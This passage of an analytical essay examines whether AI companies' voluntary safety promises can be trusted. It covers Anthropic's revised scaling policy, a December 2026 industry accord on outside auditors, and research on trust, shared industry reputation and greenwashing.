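Exceptions of this kind become more worrying as more companies adopt them. If six developers each have a 10% chance of relaxing their safeguards for reasons of their own, there is a 47% chance that at least one will, and the others may then follow without breaking any promise. A set of conditional promises is therefore not much stronger than the promise of the least careful company.

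### Telling a revision from a retreat

Safety frameworks have to change, because nobody in 2023 could specify the right tests for the models of 2026. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They considered the last option the most honest.

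Mayer and colleagues treat a match between words and deeds as a sign of integrity, and a company can restore that match by changing either one. Changing the words is honest about the future, but anyone who relied on the old words has still lost something. An employee may have joined Anthropic because of the promise to pause, and a legislator may have accepted a weaker law because of it. A promise that binds a company is valuable only because it is hard to withdraw later.

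Outsiders can ask several things about any such change:

- Did it come before the old rule began to bind? Anthropic does badly here, because it dropped the research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule it out.
- Did the company learn something new? The ambiguity of the tests was a real discovery. The existence of less careful rivals was not, since even the 2023 policy contained an exception for them.
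- Does the new text still forbid anything profitable? Anthropic must keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. That is something, though the protections were already in place.
- Can outsiders check what replaced the old promise? This is the new policy's best feature. Anthropic now publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. The policy provides for outside reviewers, in some circumstances, who can publish their disagreements, and for a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its own procedures.
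- Does the company support a law that would impose the old rule on everyone? If careless rivals are the problem, a law would solve it. Anthropic's policy now recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers, but Williams and Freund think its lobbying lags behind its own logic.

By these standards, the February revision weakened Anthropic's commitment to pausing but improved disclosure. That improvement continued in April, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The targets in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are harder to judge. The company reported in April that it had met two of them within six weeks, but one was to launch some research projects and the other was to write an internal report.

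### What became of the September promises

The leaders of four companies endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, but the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models in September, but it did so because of an incident with one of them.

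The leaders had called on the whole field to slow down but hadn't promised to do so alone, so this doesn't amount to a broken promise. The Future of Life Institute had already examined similar statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive that summer. It found that each would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies had committed to pausing first or defined what would start or end a pause.

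Outsiders also can't tell whether any of the four has slowed down. Release dates are public, but a company could postpone a launch while training its next model faster, or train more slowly while selling models it finished in the summer. The best evidence would be records of how much computing power each company uses for training, but the companies don't publish them.

The September accord is easier to follow, because its signatories promised specific steps. For two months those steps had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met President Trump's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

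| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it is following the accord | January 2027 |

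No deadline had passed by 6 December, so no company had missed one. The White House's list gives dates but doesn't name any auditors. The companies took 65 days to agree on when they would hire an auditor, which is slow for an industry that sometimes releases two models in a week, but much faster than a new law would have been.

The steps also leave the companies a lot of discretion. They have agreed to hire an auditor by a certain date, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. According to Business Standard, the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The White House's wording in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) confirms that the last item is only an aim. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so the company could meet this aim without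 changing anything.

In February 2027 outsiders should be able to find out who the auditors are, whether the companies chose and paid them, and whether each committee has met. Unless the companies tell them, they will probably not learn what the auditors found or whether a committee ever blocked a release that a chief executive wanted.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported a study in which 103 students imagined living near a nuclear power plant and rated how much each of 45 news items would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, lowered trust sharply, while good news, such as a year without any reported problems, raised it only slightly. Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. Failures are specific events that make the news, whereas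 safety consists mostly of nothing happening. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news, and those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The asymmetry can be rational. Suppose again that someone puts the chance that a developer is careful at 30%. Suppose also that a careful developer keeps its promises in 95% of years and a careless one in 80%, because most promises are easy to keep in most years. A year of kept promises raises the estimate to 34%, while a year with a broken promise lowers it to 10%. It would then take about eight years of kept promises to bring the estimate back to 30%.

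A promise that is hard to keep is different. If 80% of careful developers would keep it but only 20% of careless ones would, keeping it once fully makes up for the breach. Anthropic may have benefited from something like this in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause on the 24th, and by the 27th the news was full of its refusal to give way to the Pentagon, which brought Claude a surge of new users. Most of them had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company may have lost little public trust by changing it.

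On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The share sale was still the largest on record.

One piece of good news in Slovic's study did raise the students' trust substantially, and more than any other. The plant set up a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe. The accord gives nobody outside the companies a power like that, and it can be hard to tell who holds it inside them. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

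Later research suggests the asymmetry is weaker for people with firm opinions. In a British study of genetically modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found that people tended to interpret news in line with their existing attitudes. Many Americans have no settled view of individual AI developers, so they may be more easily swayed than most by a first bad impression.

### A reputation the whole industry shares

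A public that can't tell companies apart will blame all of them for what one has done. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this a reputation commons, after the shared pasture that each farmer has a reason to overgraze. Suppose one of six equal-sized developers gains 100 by breaking a promise, and the scandal costs the industry 300. If customers know who did it, that developer bears the whole loss and ends up 200 worse off. If they blame all six equally, it loses only 50 and ends up 50 better off, while its rivals lose 250 between them.

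AI looks like a commons of this type, since most American adults have no opinion of Anthropic and don't know who runs it. A careful company can respond by distinguishing itself from its rivals or by trying to make them behave better. Trump was counting on the second approach when he predicted that the accord's signatories would police one another.

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In the program's early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

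*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic releases by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using figures that plants had to report to the government. Members were dirtier than comparable companies before the programme started, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Companies did not join at random, so this does not prove that membership slowed their improvement, but there was no sign that it made them cleaner. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for the differences between companies and found that members' plants ended up about 16% more polluting than similar plants outside the programme.

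Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank once Responsible Care existed. The programme evidently reassured investors, although its members' pollution did not justify their confidence.

The comparison with AI is uncomfortable but inexact. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the first companies to sign the White House commitments tended to score higher than later signatories, though this may only mean that large companies publish more. The accord also provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at the start. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four industry programmes and found that one with a credible threat of expulsion avoided attracting the worst performers. The accord doesn't mention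 expulsion, which would be an embarrassment at most. Anyone could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working only because the chemical industry had an official record of pollution. There is no equivalent record of how carefully AI companies handle their models.

### Whether exposure leads to demand for law

Voters might demand regulation if companies are caught exaggerating their precautions, and fear of that could keep companies honest. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary environmental measures by supermarkets or car importers. A third read about the measures and then read a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or making a business look greener than it is.

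The accusation did worsen people's opinions of the companies. Compared with the neutral text, it reduced belief that the voluntary measures were effective by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale, which is a large effect for a single article. It also made people more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest.

Compared with the neutral text, the accusation had no significant effect on support for compulsory reporting or strict legal limits. Compared with reading only about the voluntary measures, it raised support for compulsory reporting by 0.16 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

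Some people may already have supported regulation too strongly for the accusation to raise their support much. Average support for legal limits on disposable products was 5.1 out of 7 among those who read the neutral text. People on the political right, who were initially less supportive of regulation, did become more supportive after reading the accusation. In the supermarket case, the accusation made some respondents more likely to hold consumers responsible for plastic waste, so they seem to have blamed themselves.

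Support for AI regulation is also already high, so a scandal over a broken promise might likewise change what Americans think of a company without changing what they want from Congress. The experiment is a limited guide, because its participants read one short article about packaging or cars, and the article accused companies of exaggerating, not of abandoning a written commitment. But Kolcava concludes that short-run swings in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies in line, and that organised campaigns and legally binding official targets are more likely to work. A developer that quietly weakens a promise probably has more to fear from reporters, state attorneys general or large groups of angry experts than from the average voter.
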